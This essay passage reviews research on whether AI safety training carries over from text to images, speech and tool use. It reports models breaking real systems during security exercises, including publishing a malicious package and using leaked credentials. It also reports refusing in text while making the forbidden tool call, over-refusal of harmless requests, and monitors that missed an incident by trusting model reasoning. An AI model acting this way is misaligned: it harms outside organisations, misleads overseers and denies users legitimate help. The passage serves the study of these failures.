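Refusal carried over fairly well to images of words, but much less well to images of scenes. The last column probably overstates the harm, because a picture can be vaguer than a sentence, and a model that misread it and listed harmless steps counted as not refusing. Misreading is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B presumably interpret images about equally well, yet one refused 93% of the pictures and the other 51%.

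Xiao and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-8B, which responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the danger was in the words and 53.3% when it was in the picture. They read 200 of the model's failures. In 37%, the response gave no sign that the model had detected the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to that part without treating it as dangerous, for example by identifying a firearm and then explaining how to swap its parts.

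Attaching a blank image can also change how often a model refuses. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to harmless requests that touched on deception or harassment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them without the image and 63% with it, and GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and two open-weight models refused less often with the image. The models whose refusal rates changed depend on an irrelevant feature of the input, much as the cube-lifting policy depended on the colour of the table. A fair comparison of text with pictures therefore needs a blank image as a control. Li and colleagues included one for typed harmful requests, and it changed most models' refusal rates by only a few percentage points.

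### Speech, and dangers that only the voice reveals

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and spoken versions of the same requests. When the words themselves were harmful, the models refused about as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in clear speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%). Some older models refused less often in speech. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1.0% of typed harmful requests and 6.9% of the same requests spoken in a neutral voice. For Typhoon-audio, the figures were 56% and 84%.

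Other safeguards carried over less well. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed secrets such as passwords and account numbers in 24% of tests with typed input, but in 78% of tests with clear speech.

The largest failures came when the words were harmless but the situation was dangerous, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. A response counted as aware of the danger if it mentioned the cue, in this case the child, and either gave a warning or declined.

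| Cue | Best speech model | GPT-4o-Audio | Text model, cue written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker is a child | 49.3% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| Speaker's speech is slurred | 76.1% | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Speaker is angry | 20.0% | 0.0% | 88.8% |
| A child is audible nearby | 49.3% | 0.0% | 99.5% |

The last column gives the safest result from three text models, so it doesn't measure what any one speech model lost. But the leading speech models could usually identify the cue when asked about it directly, and every prompt had reminded them that the voice and background might matter. A better microphone would therefore not correct their failure. It is closer to that of the Waymo cars that recognised a stopped school bus and drove on than to that of the colour camera over the pan of wax, which could not show the temperature.

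### What adding vision does to earlier safety training

Training a model to use images can also weaken the refusals it had learned. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered unsafe text and images out of a training set, then used it to add vision to Llama-2 Chat, a model with extensive safety training in text. They also tried several kinds of safety training on this model and on Tulu-2, which had started with less safety training.

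| Model | Harmful responses, text tests | Harmful responses, image tests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat, before vision | 10.4% | n/a | 68.0% |
| With vision | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| With vision, image safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| With vision, image safety examples afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu-2 with vision | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
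| Same, text safety training afterwards | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Same, image safety training afterwards | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Adding vision made harmful responses to text about five times as common, although the training data contained little or nothing unsafe. The jump from 54.4% on text to 96.2% on images does not measure transfer, because the two tests used different requests. In the Tulu-2 rows, which are a better test, further safety training in text removed over a third of the harmful responses to text but only about a twentieth of those to images. Transfer could also fail from images to text. When Lee and colleagues mixed image safety examples into Llama-2's vision training, harmful responses nearly disappeared from the image tests but stayed common in the text tests.

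The model that scored 3.1% for images gave harmful responses 39.5% of the time on a test where the picture and the words are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

The original text-only Llama-2 refused 68.0% of harmless requests. Adding vision lowered that to 19.6%, and safety training then raised it to 73.2% in the safest version. Much of the apparent gain in helpfulness from adding vision was therefore probably a loss of caution.

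These are old models, and the ones Li and colleagues tested refuse most typed requests despite having vision, so developers have evidently found ways to keep or restore refusal in text. The comparison still needs a text baseline for each model. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that several open models refused fewer medical requests when part of the request was in an image. On the other subjects, they already refused few typed requests, so moving part of the request into an image could not lower refusals much.

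### How much safety training with images restores

More recent safety training helps, but the results are uneven. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers models that either answer questions about an image or give the location of something in it. On a subject kept out of the safety training, one model refused 45.7% of harmful requests when it had to answer a question but only 4.9% when it had to give a location. Safety training raised the refusal rate for location requests to 68.9%. The paper also cites results for Qwen3-VL-8B in which two earlier methods raised the share of harmless requests refused from 21% to 64% in one case and 95% in the other.

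Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, trained a student model using a teacher model with privileged information, as robot designers do. Both models received the image and the request, but only the teacher received notes on what the two implied together. The student wrote a response, and training moved its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. As in DAgger, the teacher corrected the student's own behaviour. Responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 43.9% to 53.5%.

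The teacher's notes had to stay within what the image and request supported. In a separate test of the teacher alone, notes from an existing dataset, some of which guessed at hidden motives, raised its refusals from 12.9% to 45.0% and lowered its safe and helpful responses from 25.0% to 11.7%. With notes limited to the image and request, safe and helpful responses rose to 41.7%. Yoo and colleagues had similarly limited their robot's teacher to what the student's camera could show.

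Developers now test image requests separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model generally responded more safely than its predecessor to disallowed requests combining text and images. This shows progress on such requests, but it doesn't measure how well safety training in text carries over to images, because the test does not compare these requests with the same requests in text alone.

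### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A model connected to software tools can do harm by placing a trade or changing a student's grade, whatever it writes. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models 384 harmful requests each, first as plain chat and then with tools available. They counted

unsafe tool calls among requests refused in chat / requests refused in chat

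Qwen3-14B refused 289 requests in chat but, when given tools, made an unsafe tool call for 150 of them (52%). The rate for the other models ranged from 10% to 29%. The requests were also reworded to mention specific tools, so access to tools may not explain all of the unsafe calls.

Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it had not learned to act more safely. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools less than the other models did for harmless requests, so its low rate came partly from doing little, as with the racing cars that never finished a stage.

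In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that a model can refuse in its text and carry out the forbidden action in the same response, so someone who read only the text would count the response as safe. All six models they tested did this at least occasionally, and 219 cases remained when the instructions stressed safety.

### Models that were told they were in a simulation

Acting safely on a real system also depends on recognising that it is real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen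 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first treated the cases known in July as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said that the systems were real at about 1% of its steps.

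That comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had not seen the instruction ruling out internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether each system was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the system was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

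Other Claude models failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. In most reruns from the point where it realised this, it continued the attack.

A correct rule can fail when the agent is wrong about its surroundings, as when the Cruise taxi misclassified its collision and pulled over. But the taxi's lidar no longer detected most of the pedestrian, while Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence and gave it too little weight. More evidence of the same kind changed the model's statements far more than its actions. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

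Anthropic's monitors that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated. A robot's monitor that shares the policy's camera has the same weakness. Monitors that check and block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably in later tests. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, a precaution that does not depend on the model's conclusions about its environment.
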